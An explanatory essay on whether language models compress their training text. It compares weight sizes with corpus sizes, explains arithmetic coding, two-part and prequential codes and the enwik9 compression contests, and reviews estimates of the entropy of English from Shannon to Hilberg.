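# Compression and language model ability: how much of human text the weights hold

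## The size of a model beside the text it was trained on

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers make the models by training a neural network on enormous amounts of text. The finished network takes up far less storage than that text, about one four-thousandth as much in one well-documented case. It can still answer questions about much of the text, and it occasionally reproduces a passage word for word. Many people describe this as compression. Whether that description fits depends on what compression means, which takes a few terms from computing and information theory to explain.

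### Tokens, weights and bits

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one splits into pieces such as "pre" or "ized". A token of English covers four to five characters on average, which is also four to five bytes, since plain text stores each ordinary English character in one byte (eight bits).

The network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. An artificial neuron with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2, applies a simple fixed function to the result, and passes the output to the next layer. Next-token training sets the weights by feeding the network real text, comparing its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusting the weights slightly to make that token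 more likely. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", the adjustment raises the probability of "Paris" after the first five words. The weights retain information from the text only because it helped predict some next token, since nobody enters text or facts into the network directly.

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. A roll of an eight-sided die takes three bits. Entropy is the average number of bits per outcome for a source with known odds, H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, because its tosses are more predictable. Text is also predictable. In English, the letter after a "q" is nearly always "u", so it carries almost no information.

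Entropy belongs to a source. Code length belongs to a particular text and a particular model, and is the number of bits it takes to record that text exactly with the help of the model's predictions:

code length = −Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

A model that gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 needs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits to encode them. In *Uncheatable Eval*, a benchmark that scores models by their code length on newly published text, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) point out that code length is the quantity developers already minimize in training, expressed in base 2. The bits are spread very unevenly across a text. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) give the example of answering "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but after the "M" the rest takes almost no bits.

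Compression can be lossless or lossy. Lossless compression shortens a file so that the original can be recovered exactly, as when "8 × a" stands for "aaaaaaaa". Lossy compression discards some information to make the file smaller, as JPEG does with fine detail in photographs.

### Wolfram's observation

In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (February 2023), the physicist Stephen Wolfram compared the size of ChatGPT's model with the size of its training text. ChatGPT then ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, trained on a few hundred billion words, some used several times and others only once. Wolfram found it somewhat surprising that the numbers of weights and words were about the same. He wrote that the text is certainly not "directly stored" in the network, which contains only numbers of limited precision that encode the text's overall structure in some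 distributed way. But with a bit less than one weight per word, there seemed to be "rather little 'compression'" of the training data.

This led Wolfram to ask what the "effective information content" of language is, meaning how much it would take to capture human language and what people typically say in it. He acknowledged that there was no theory to answer this. But the network cannot work as a table of which words follow which. With 40,000 common words there are 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion triples, far more than the available text could cover, and there are more possible twenty-word sequences than particles in the universe. The network therefore has to estimate probabilities for sequences that never occurred in its training text, and it can do this well only if language follows rules much more compact than a list of its sentences.

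Wolfram concluded from the network's success at this that language is "at a fundamental level somehow simpler than it seems", and that training had found regularities that nobody had yet written down. He expected other regularities, beyond the familiar ones of grammar, to govern meaning, since a sentence like "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish" is grammatical but still nonsense.

The ratio of about one weight per word does little to support Wolfram's conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. If each weight takes two bytes, a common storage format, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes (GB). Its 300 billion words of training text, at about six bytes each including spaces, take up about 1,800 GB. The model is then about a fifth of the size of its text, which is too large to be much evidence of hidden simplicity. Wolfram's argument depends on the other fact, that a finite network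 can handle sentences it has never processed before.

The number of weights in a model is also a poor measure of how much it had to learn. Wolfram trained a small transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on strings of balanced parentheses, a language whose grammar can be stated in one sentence. The network had about 400,000 weights and needed about 10 million examples, and it still gave a 15 percent probability to a closing parenthesis that would have broken the rule. Wolfram thought ChatGPT's weights were very likely also far from the shortest possible description of what they encode.

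### How the ratio has changed

The ratio of one weight per word applied to GPT-3 and other models of its period. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report from Meta's Llama team, describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and a training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. The smallest model therefore had nearly 1,900 training tokens per weight.

Comparing the size of the text with that of the model requires the number of bytes per token. Pagnoni and colleagues put the average Llama 3 token at 4.4 bytes, and at about 4.5 on a training mixture of text and code. At 4.5 bytes each, fifteen trillion tokens are about 67 TB of text. Eight billion weights at two bytes each are 16 GB, so the text is around 4,200 times larger than the model. The Llama team's figure of 3.94 characters per token, from a sample of English, would give 59 TB and a ratio of 3,700 to 1, so the ratio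 is roughly 4,000 to 1.

A very different figure is in circulation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, set the same 8-billion-weight model at 32 GB and the same 15 trillion tokens at 7 TB, which works out at about 220 to 1. The 32 GB is a matter of format, four bytes per weight instead of two. The 7 TB looks like a slip. It allows less than half a byte per token, whereas a bare list of token numbers from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 would already need 17 bits, a little over two bytes, for each entry. (The figure appears only in their introduction, and their measurements do not depend on it.)

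The ratio is far below 4,000 to 1 for at least one recent model. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes an open model with 314 billion weights and about 12.5 trillion training tokens. The model uses only 13.2 billion of its weights to process each token, but a user has to store all of them, which takes 628 GB at two bytes each. Its tokens are unusually long because one token can span several words, such as "of the". They average 5.68 bytes on English and 4.07 on code, so the training text is between about 51 and 71 TB, and the ratio is roughly 100 to 1.

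Small models can have far more training text per weight than large ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, or about 21,000 tokens per weight. An appendix to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives the same token count for a Qwen3 model with 8.2 billion weights. The table below assumes four bytes per token for Qwen3, 4.5 for Llama 3, and two bytes per weight for all models.

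| Model | Weights | Training text | Size of text | Size of weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | about 300 billion words | 1.8 TB | 350 GB | 5 to 1 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens | 70 TB | 810 GB | 90 to 1 |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 12.5 trillion tokens | about 60 TB | 628 GB | 100 to 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 67 TB | 140 GB | 480 to 1 |
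| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 67 TB | 16 GB | 4,200 to 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 144 TB | 16 GB | 9,000 to 1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 144 TB | 3.4 GB | 42,000 to 1 |

The ratio of training text to weights varies between models mostly for economic reasons. A given amount of training computation has a best split between a larger network and more text. The Llama team estimated from experiments that the best split for its largest budget was 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per weight. Its 405-billion-weight model follows that estimate. The team trained its smaller models for much longer than the best split would require, because extra text keeps improving a small model and a small model is cheap to run. Pagnoni and colleagues estimate that models of the 8-billion class, such as Llama 3.1, receive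 about a hundred times more text than would be optimal for training alone.

The Llama team trained all three models on essentially the same corpus, yet the ratio varies almost fiftyfold between them, so it cannot measure how much information human text contains. The smaller models do perform worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, the versions tuned for chat score 69.4, 83.6 and 87.3 percent, from smallest to largest.

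The table also overstates how much distinct human writing is behind each model, and the token counts alone aren't enough to determine by how much. The Llama team removed near-identical documents and heavily repeated lines before training, so obvious copies don't inflate the 67 TB, but late in training it gave extra weight to some high-quality sources. Motif's corpus includes machine-written question-and-answer pairs.

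### Why this is not yet a compression ratio

The 67 TB of training text cannot be recovered from the 16 GB model alone, so 4,000 to 1 is not a lossless compression ratio. Run on its own, the model generates one plausible token after another, and the training corpus is only one of a vast number of plausible texts. Reproducing the corpus requires extra information to specify the right token wherever the model's predictions leave the choice open. The code length is the size of that extra information.

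Tan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to losslessly compress news articles to 8.0 percent of their original size. The articles were collected in July 2026, well after the model was trained. Across fourteen kinds of text, the compressed size averaged 6.8 percent of the original, ranging from under 4 percent for C++ code to almost 10 percent for English fiction. These figures exclude the model's weights, which anyone decompressing the text also needs.

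If the training text is about as predictable for the model as this newer text, the 67 TB would shrink to about 5 TB. That may be an overestimate, because the weights have already adjusted to the training text, which probably makes it somewhat more predictable. An exact copy of the corpus would consist of 16 GB of weights plus some 300 times as much in corrections, so the lossless compression ratio would be about 13 to 1, rather than the 4,000 to 1 obtained by counting only the weights.

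Those 5 TB amount to between two and a half and three bits per token, about the uncertainty of a choice among six or seven equally likely options. For the 16 GB of weights to hold the whole corpus on their own, each token would have to take up less than a hundredth of a bit on average.

GPT-3, the model that Wolfram wrote about, was in principle large enough to contain its training text in compressed form. Its 1.8 TB of text, compressed at the rates that Llama 3.1 8B achieves, would take up roughly 130 GB, well under the 350 GB of its weights. In practice, though, training fills far less than the sixteen bits of each weight, about 3.6 by the estimate of Morris and colleagues. A model like Llama 3 8B is too small by a factor of hundreds under any of these assumptions, so most of the details of its text must be missing.

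The weights can be called a lossy compression of the text, as in the writer Ted Chiang's 2023 comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. But a lossy compression ratio means little without a stated limit on error, because with no limit even a novel's title counts as a compressed version of the novel, at a ratio of many thousands to one.

### Two explanations

One explanation for how so small a file can answer questions about so much text is Wolfram's idea that human text contains little information once its regularities are known. In its strong form, this would mean that a good enough predictor could reconstruct nearly all text from very little information, and that the two or three bits per token that remain for Llama 3 8B are mostly due to that model's limitations. A weaker form, which seems to me closer to what Wolfram had in mind, is that the rules of language and common knowledge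 are compact enough to fit in the weights, whether or not the remaining details are.

The other explanation is that a model can lose most of the text without readers noticing. People who ask a model about a book seldom want its exact sentences. They accept a paraphrase and often miss a wrong date. If this is right, the weights should lack the wording of most training text, and errors should be most common in details that the text rarely mentions.

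The explanations are compatible, and each could account for part of the gap. For example, thousands of web pages name Mozart as the composer of *The Magic Flute*, in thousands of different sentences. Because the pages agree, a model needs to store the fact only once, which is the first kind of saving. Because the person asking wants the name and doesn't care which page it came from, the model doesn't need to store any of the sentences, which is the second kind.

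## How a language model compresses text without loss

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses a model's probabilities to compress text into a file whose size almost exactly matches the code length. It needs only the probability of each possible next token, so any language model can compress text without loss and without further training.

### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding represents a whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in a fixed order, giving each a share equal to the probability the model assigns it. It keeps the share of the text's actual first token. Then it runs the model again for the second token, divides the remaining interval in proportion to the new probabilities, and continues to the end of the text.

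Suppose the text is "The cat slept" and, to keep the example small, the model allows only three or four options for each word.

| Probabilities, in order | Actual token | Interval that remains | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1/4, My 1/4, The 1/2 | The | 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 |
| cat 1/4, dog 1/2, man 1/4 | cat | 0.5 to 0.625 | 1/8 |
| ran 1/4, sat 1/2, slept 1/8, was 1/8 | slept | 0.59375 to 0.609375 | 1/64 |

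The final width is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, which is the probability the model gave the whole text. The encoder now needs a short binary number that identifies this interval. Each binary digit selects one half of the remaining range. A first digit of 1 selects the range from 0.5 to 1, and a 0 after it selects the lower half of that range, from 0.5 to 0.75. Six digits can distinguish 64 equal pieces, and 100110 stands for the piece from 38/64 to 39/64, which is exactly the final interval, 0.59375 to 0.609375. The compressed text is therefore 100110. Its length of six bits is the sum of the three tokens' code lengths, 1 + 2 + 3.

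The decoder has these six bits and the same model. It reads 100110 as the number 0.59375 and runs the model on an empty text, which gives the same probabilities for "A", "My" and "The" as the encoder used. The number lies in the upper half of the interval, so the first token is "The". Running the model on "The" divides the upper half among "cat", "dog" and "man", and 0.59375 falls in the share of "cat", which ends at 0.625. After "The cat", the share of "slept" begins at 0.59375, so the third token is "slept". Real coders also send the length of the text, or a token that marks its end, so that decoding stops at the right place.

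The example takes exactly six bits because its interval coincides with a six-digit piece. Intervals usually don't match a piece exactly. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the four-letter string "AIXI", whose final interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341. That width corresponds to 5.7 bits, but the largest binary piece that fits inside the interval takes seven digits to specify. The excess is always less than two bits for the whole text, however long it is. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) likewise puts the excess at a couple of bits for long sequences. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic adds a negligible amount more.

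Older methods such as Huffman coding use at least one bit per token when they give each token its own string of bits. Arithmetic coding can use much less. A token with a probability of 99 percent narrows the interval by only 1 percent, which adds 0.0145 bits, so a thousand such tokens in a row take about 15 bits instead of a thousand. This matters for text because much of it is nearly certain, like the rest of "Mozart" after the "M". A token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten bits. A token with a probability of zero would be impossible to encode, since its share of the interval would have no width, but language models normally assign every token at least a tiny probability.

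### The same model at both ends

Decoding works only if both computers calculate the same probabilities. If a rounding difference moves a boundary past the encoded number, the decoder picks the wrong token, and everything after it is likely to be wrong too, because each later prediction depends on the earlier text. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, don't guarantee identical results. The order in which they add numbers can vary with how many requests they handle at once, which slightly changes the rounding.

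UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes how nondeterminism held up a compressor at the University of Washington for about a year, until the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a way to make models run deterministically. The compressor, LLMc, replaces each token with its rank in the model's list of predictions, with 1 for the most likely token. Most ranks are small numbers, which take little space, and the decoder recovers the text by running the same model and looking up each rank. Ranks are less sensitive to small numerical errors than an arithmetic code is, as long as the order of the predictions stays the same. But the most likely token gets rank 1 whether its probability is 99 percent or 30 percent, so ranks alone generally take more space than an arithmetic code based on the same predictions. The lab reports that LLMc outperformed ZIP and LZMA, two conventional compressors,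 on Wikipedia, narrative text and scientific abstracts.

Compression with a language model is also slow, since both computers have to run the model over every token. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) reached 181 kilobytes per second on an Nvidia A100 GPU, almost 19 times as fast as an earlier implementation, while shrinking text by a factor of 7.17. At this speed a gigabyte takes an hour and a half, and the 67 TB of Llama 3's training text would take one such GPU nearly twelve years.

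### Wikipedia, images and speech

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave the best-known demonstration that large language models compress well. They used one gigabyte each of text, images and audio. The text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, including markup. The images were small greyscale patches, with one byte per pixel, taken from the labeled photographs in ImageNet. The audio was speech from LibriSpeech, a set of recorded audiobooks. The models could take in only a little data at once, so the team cut the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each chunk separately.

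The largest model tested was DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights. The models were compared with gzip and LZMA2, which look for repeated strings in any kind of file, and with two specialized formats, PNG for images and FLAC for audio. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The conventional programs had an advantage because they worked on whole files, while the models worked on chunks.

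| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with program or weights included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

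Leaving its weights aside, Chinchilla beat every conventional compressor on all three kinds of data. (The abstract of the paper gives 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech, which doesn't match the paper's own results table. Chinchilla comes first with either set of figures.)

The results for images and speech are surprising for a model trained mainly on text, and they understate how well the models compressed the data they processed. The models accept only text, so the team converted each byte into one of 128 characters by removing its last bit, and stored the removed bits uncompressed. Those bits account for 12.5 percentage points of every image and speech result. More than half of Chinchilla's 21.0 percent for speech is therefore bits the model never processed.

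Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed throughout and probably held little about photographs or sound waves. But its predictions depend on everything earlier in the chunk, so a model that has learned to pick up patterns in general can adapt to an unfamiliar kind of data. Consistent with this, compression usually improved quickly as the sequence got longer. Small transformers that the team had trained only on Wikipedia text did not adapt, and they turned the images and speech into files about twice the original size. Chinchilla could not shrink random data, which came out at 100.8 percent of its original size. No lossless compressor can shrink every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones and each compressed file can stand for only one original.

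The 8.3 percent for text is weaker evidence because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have memorized some passages. Later tests suggest that memorization is not the main reason for such low figures. Llama 3.1 8B, as the previous section reported, compressed newly published text to 6.8 percent on average. *Nacrith* (2026), a compressor built on a much smaller model, needed 0.94 bits per byte on the first tenth of enwik9 and 0.72 on text published after the model's training data ended, though the second figure comes from a single document.

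Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe a system called LMCompress in *Lossless data compression by large models*. They report compression ratios twice those of JPEG-XL for images, FLAC for audio and H.264 for video, and four times that of bz2 for text. The program bzip2, which produces bz2 files, shrinks enwik9 to about 25 percent of its original size. A ratio four times higher would shrink it to about 6 percent, close to what Llama 3.1 8B achieves on new text.

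A compressor can also be used to predict text. If adding a character would make the compressor's output three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that character a probability of 2⁻³, or one in eight. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to continue a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords, and it produced mostly strings of jumbled letters. Evidently, a compressor can shrink a text to a third of its size with very little knowledge of the language. Chinchilla continued the passage with grammatical sentences about peers and their titles, which were plausible in style whether or not they were true.

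### Counting the weights

The last column of the table reverses the ranking. It adds the size of the decompression program to the compressed text, and for a language model that program includes the weights. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so a receiver starting with nothing would need 140 times as much data as the file contains. By this measure gzip beats Chinchilla by a factor of more than 400. The best result in the table comes from the transformer with 3.2 million weights, which occupy only about 6 MB and were trained on the first tenth of the same file. Tsai (2026) later used an existing language model, with no additional training, to compress enwik9 to around 18 percent of its original size, including the size of the model.

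Whether to count the model's weights as part of the compressed size depends on the question. Two people who both have Llama 3 on their computers can leave its weights out when they exchange compressed messages. But a claim about how much information a text contains has to include them, because otherwise one could store the text itself in the decompressor and transmit nothing.

A description that consists of a model followed by the data, encoded with that model's predictions, is a two-part code:

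total size = size of the model + code length of the data under the model

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one with the smallest total of the bits needed to state the model and the bits needed to encode the data with it. Suppose 1,000 coin tosses produce 900 heads. A model that treats the coin as fair takes almost no space to state, but the tosses then need 1,000 bits. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 takes about ten bits to state, since it has to specify the number of heads, but the tosses then need only 469 bits, for a total of about 479. A model that lists the result of every toss would predict the data perfectly, but the list would take 1,000 bits. The best of the three is therefore the model with the 0.9 probability, which captures the one regularity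 in the data and treats the rest as noise.

Under the same rule, the best size for a language model depends on the amount of text. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes on Wikipedia text and found that, for each file size, adding weights helped only until the extra weights took up more space than their better predictions saved. The best model size was larger for larger files. If Chinchilla compressed any amount of similar text to 8.3 percent of its original size, its two-part code would become smaller than LZMA2's output at around 950 GB of text.

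Llama 3 8B was trained on far more text than that. At an illustrative rate of 0.6 bits per byte, the two-part code for its training text is about 5 TB. The weights make up only 0.3 percent of that total, and the corrections make up the rest.

On this much text, even a far larger model could give a shorter total. Llama 3 405B has about 794 GB more weights than the 8B model, which adds 0.095 bits per byte when spread over 67 TB of text. The larger model would therefore give the shorter total if it compressed the text to less than about 0.505 bits per byte, compared with 0.6 for the smaller model.

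The 16 GB figure is only an upper limit on the space the model requires. It comes from storing each weight in two bytes, and a less precise format might give nearly the same predictions. Conventional compressors don't shrink the weights much. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip and LZMA2 reduced the weights of a small transformer to 92 and 89 percent of their original size. The size of a weights file alone is therefore a poor measure of how much of the training text's information it holds.

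### Sending the training program instead

With a prequential code, the sender need not transmit the model's weights. A training program produces the weights from text, so a receiver that is going to get the text anyway can repeat the training.

The sender and receiver start with the same short program, which specifies the network, its initial weights and the training procedure. The sender compresses the first block of text using the untrained network, whose predictions are nearly useless, and the receiver decodes it using an identical untrained network. Both now have the block, so they train their networks on it and arrive at the same new weights. The sender compresses the second block with the improved network, the receiver decodes it, and both train again. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and a fully trained model.

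total size = size of the training program + code length of each block under the model as it was before training on that block

In this code, the model's contribution to the total length comes from the poor compression of the early text. If the model sees each piece of text only once, the total can be calculated from an ordinary training record by adding up the code length of each block when it first appeared. The drawback is computing time, since the receiver must repeat the entire training run to open the file. For this reason, Delétang and colleagues used only two-part codes for their large models, though they noted that prequential codes give better results for networks with many weights relative to their data.

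*tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The program compressed enwik9 to 105.39 MB using a transformer with 163 million weights that keeps learning as it works through the file. At two bytes each, the final weights would take up 326 MB, which is more than three times the size of the compressed file and slightly more than gzip's output. A two-part code would have to store the encoded text as well. In place of the final weights, the tufazip file contains a 4.33 MB starting model, trained in advance and stored at about one bit per weight. Its two trained layers provide the initial values for all twelve layers of the full network, which then diverge as they learn.

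An earlier compressor, *ts_zip*, uses a general-purpose language model of almost the same size as tufazip's, with 169 million weights that stay fixed. It compresses enwik9 to 135.4 MB, not counting the model. Tufazip's result is 30 MB smaller even with everything included, probably in large part because its transformer adapts to the vocabulary, markup and subjects of this particular file. Tufazip is much slower, however. On a single high-end GPU, *ts_zip* runs at up to a megabyte per second. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that tufazip takes two Nvidia B200 GPUs about a week to compress or decompress the file.

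### The compression contests

Two long-running contests use enwik9 and add the size of the decompression program to that of the compressed text. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by this total, with no limit on computing time in the main ranking. The table combines his March 2026 list with the later result for tufazip.

| Program | Method | Total size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
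| tufazip | transformer that learns during compression | 105,388,353 |
| nncp v3.2 | transformer that learns during compression | 107,261,318 |
| cmix v21 | mixture of many predictors | 108,244,767 |
| fx2-cmix | mixture of many predictors | 110,351,665 |
| xz | repeated strings | 197,368,568 |
| gzip | repeated strings | 322,630,796 |

The program nncp led the list in March. When He submitted tufazip on 7 September 2026, it entered in second place, behind a program that had also overtaken nncp. By 21 November, according to Downing, a dozen hybrid compressors, which don't rely on a neural network alone, could beat tufazip's score. The best total is therefore somewhat below 105.39 MB, a little over a tenth of the original size.

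Chinchilla's result of 8.3 percent corresponds to 83 MB for the same file, not counting its 140 GB of weights. Programs that start with almost no knowledge of English and learn from a single gigabyte of Wikipedia come within about 22 MB of that. The comparison understates how much a large model can help, because Chinchilla had to restart every 2,048 bytes, which handicapped it considerably. But the comparison still suggests that much of what helps to predict Wikipedia text can be learned from Wikipedia alone, and from far less text than a chatbot is trained on.

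The computer scientist Marcus Hutter sponsors the other contest, the Hutter Prize, because he believes that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. Entrants may use no more than 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours. These limits rule out large language models, as well as the leading programs on Mahoney's list, nncp and cmix, which took 67 and 173 hours. In the spring of 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page listed fx2-cmix, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, as the most recent winner. Its total there is 110,793,128 bytes, slightly more than on Mahoney's list, because the prize also counts the compression program. A new entry must improve on this total by at least 1 percent.

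fx2-cmix builds on cmix and, like it, combines the forecasts of many small predictors, adjusting the influence of each as it reads the file. The *fx2-cmix* documentation lists the changes that won the prize, including language processing, a dictionary, special handling of Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles. These changes show how closely contestants have fitted their programs to one file. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9 and asks whether a system that scores better is really more intelligent. A program that saves a megabyte by putting these articles in a better order has found a real regularity in the file, but it may compress other text no better.

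The size limit also affects how entrants use neural networks. Because every byte counts toward the total, a program usually needs fewer bytes to learn something from the file itself than to include it from the start. A later submission to the prize, *cmix-obias*, does include a small pretrained network, but its weights take up only 23,002 bytes.

### Two sizes for one model

The two kinds of code can be compared by subtracting from each total the code length of the text under the fully trained model. The remainder is the part of the code length due to the model. For a two-part code this is the size of the weights, and for a prequential code it is the size of the training program plus the extra bits the text took while the model was still learning.

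For tufazip, the prequential overhead is much smaller than the 326 MB of final weights, because it must be less than the 105 MB of the entire compressed file. For Llama 3 8B, the overhead may well be larger than the weights. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs about 17 bits per token, and the rate falls quickly at first and then very slowly over trillions of tokens. If the average over the whole training run were 0.61 bits per byte, compared with 0.60 for the finished model, the extra 0.01 bits on each of 67 trillion bytes would add up to 84 GB, five times the size of the weights. If the average were 0.601, the overhead would be about 8 GB, half the size of the weights.

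Neither figure is the amount of information in the model. The two-part code charges for all sixteen bits of every weight, including any that make no difference to the predictions. The prequential code charges for every bit lost to poor predictions along the way, even where the lesson took many repetitions to learn or left little trace in the final weights. Both are upper limits, and the smaller one is the more informative. (Requential codes, a more recent kind, aim at a tighter limit.)

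The compressed corpus comes to 5.04 TB if the model is counted as 16 GB of weights and 5.11 TB if it is counted as 84 GB by prequential coding, so the choice hardly matters. Corrections make up nearly all of the total in either case, and only better predictions can reduce them.

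## How unpredictable human text is

Since corrections make up nearly all of a compressed corpus, its size depends on how predictable the text is. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 0.54 bits per byte for newly published text, which is 6.8 percent of the original eight bits. Some of those bits come from what the model failed to learn. Others would remain for any predictor, because the earlier text often doesn't determine how a writer will continue a phrase like "We spent the weekend in". The entropy rate is the average uncertainty that remains for the best possible predictor when it has all the earlier text. Nobody has that predictor, so every estimate relies on an imperfect one, either a person or a program.

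### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, trying again after each wrong guess until the letter was right. The text used 27 symbols, the letters and the space, without capitals or punctuation. In one sample of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses. In a simpler version with one guess per letter, most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

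The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. Shannon imagined that an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses in the same order, and so could turn the numbers back into letters. LLMc, the compressor that stores each token's rank among a model's predictions, implements this scheme.

To find out how much context helps, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*, and ran a further test in which the guesser knew 100 letters. From the guess counts he calculated a lower and an upper bound on the entropy. The table gives some of the results. (Shannon worked out the first two rows from letter frequencies.)

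| Letters known | First guess right | Lower bound, bits per letter | Upper bound, bits per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 67% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Twenty-seven equally likely symbols would take 4.75 bits each. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English has an entropy of around one bit per letter with up to 100 letters of context, and that longer context might reduce it further. His samples were small, so 14 letters of context appear to help less than nine.

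The bounds are far apart because a guess shows which letter the person thinks is most likely, but not how much more likely it is than the others. Suppose the first guess is right 80 percent of the time and the second guess the other 20 percent. If every letter has those same 80-to-20 odds, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If instead 60 percent of the letters are certain and the rest are a toss-up between two options, the guess counts are the same but the entropy is only 0.4 bits. Shannon's formulas give these two values as the upper and lower bounds for such counts.

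The lower bound is less secure than the upper bound because Shannon proved it only for a guesser who always ranks the letters correctly. He argued from rough calculations that it also holds for people.

### Betting instead of guessing

Thomas Cover and Roger King published a better method in 1978. Their subjects bet on the next letter, dividing their current capital among the 27 symbols however they liked. The share on the correct symbol paid out at 27 times the bet, and the rest was lost:

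new capital = 27 × share bet on the correct symbol × old capital

A player who spreads the money evenly ends each round with the same amount, while one who puts half of it on the correct letter multiplies it by 13.5. The shares work as probabilities, so a bet of one half corresponds to a code length of one bit. The average code length over n letters follows from the player's winnings:

bits per letter = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂(final capital / starting capital)

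This average cannot stay below the entropy rate on a long enough text, by a theorem that the computational linguist Łukasz Dębowski (2018) restates. In the example above, a good player would bet 80 to 20 on every letter in the first case. In the second, the player would bet everything on the certain letters and half on each letter when two are equally likely. The winnings would differ even though the guess counts are the same, so betting removes the ambiguity between Shannon's bounds.

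*The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports the results of an experiment in which Cover and King had subjects bet on 75 characters of the Jefferson biography, after a passage of 1,490 characters. Individual players' bets gave estimates between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, and a weighted average of all the bets gave 1.25. At 1.25 bits per character, a player's capital grows by a factor of about 10⁷⁹ over the 75 characters.

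The figure of 1.25 bits is still only an upper bound. Mahoney, who runs the Large Text Compression Benchmark, notes that betting is tedious and that people tend to set some probabilities artificially high, which wastes capital and raises the estimate. The passage was also only 75 characters long. A conventional compressor that Teahan and Cleary had primed with Malone's other volumes on Jefferson needed 1.73 bits per character on this passage, but 1.49 on the book's whole last chapter. Language models have since scored well below the human estimates. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 0.8 bits per byte on English fiction, even though that text includes capitals and punctuation.

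### Hilberg's conjecture

Shannon took his results to show that the uncertainty per letter levels off at around 100 letters of context. The German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg disagreed in 1990. He replotted Shannon's dozen or so data points with logarithmic scales on both axes and found that they lay roughly on a straight line (Dębowski, 2011, *Excess entropy in natural language*). Hilberg conjectured that the line continues indefinitely. The total information in a text of n characters would then grow as the square root of n, and the uncertainty about the next character would shrink as 1/√n.

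A text four times as long would contain only twice as much information. If the uncertainty about the next character is 1 bit after 100 characters, it would be 0.1 bits after 10,000 and 0.01 bits after a million. Over a novel of a million characters, this adds up to about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, roughly the size of one page of plain text. At a constant 1 bit per character, the novel would contain 125 kilobytes.

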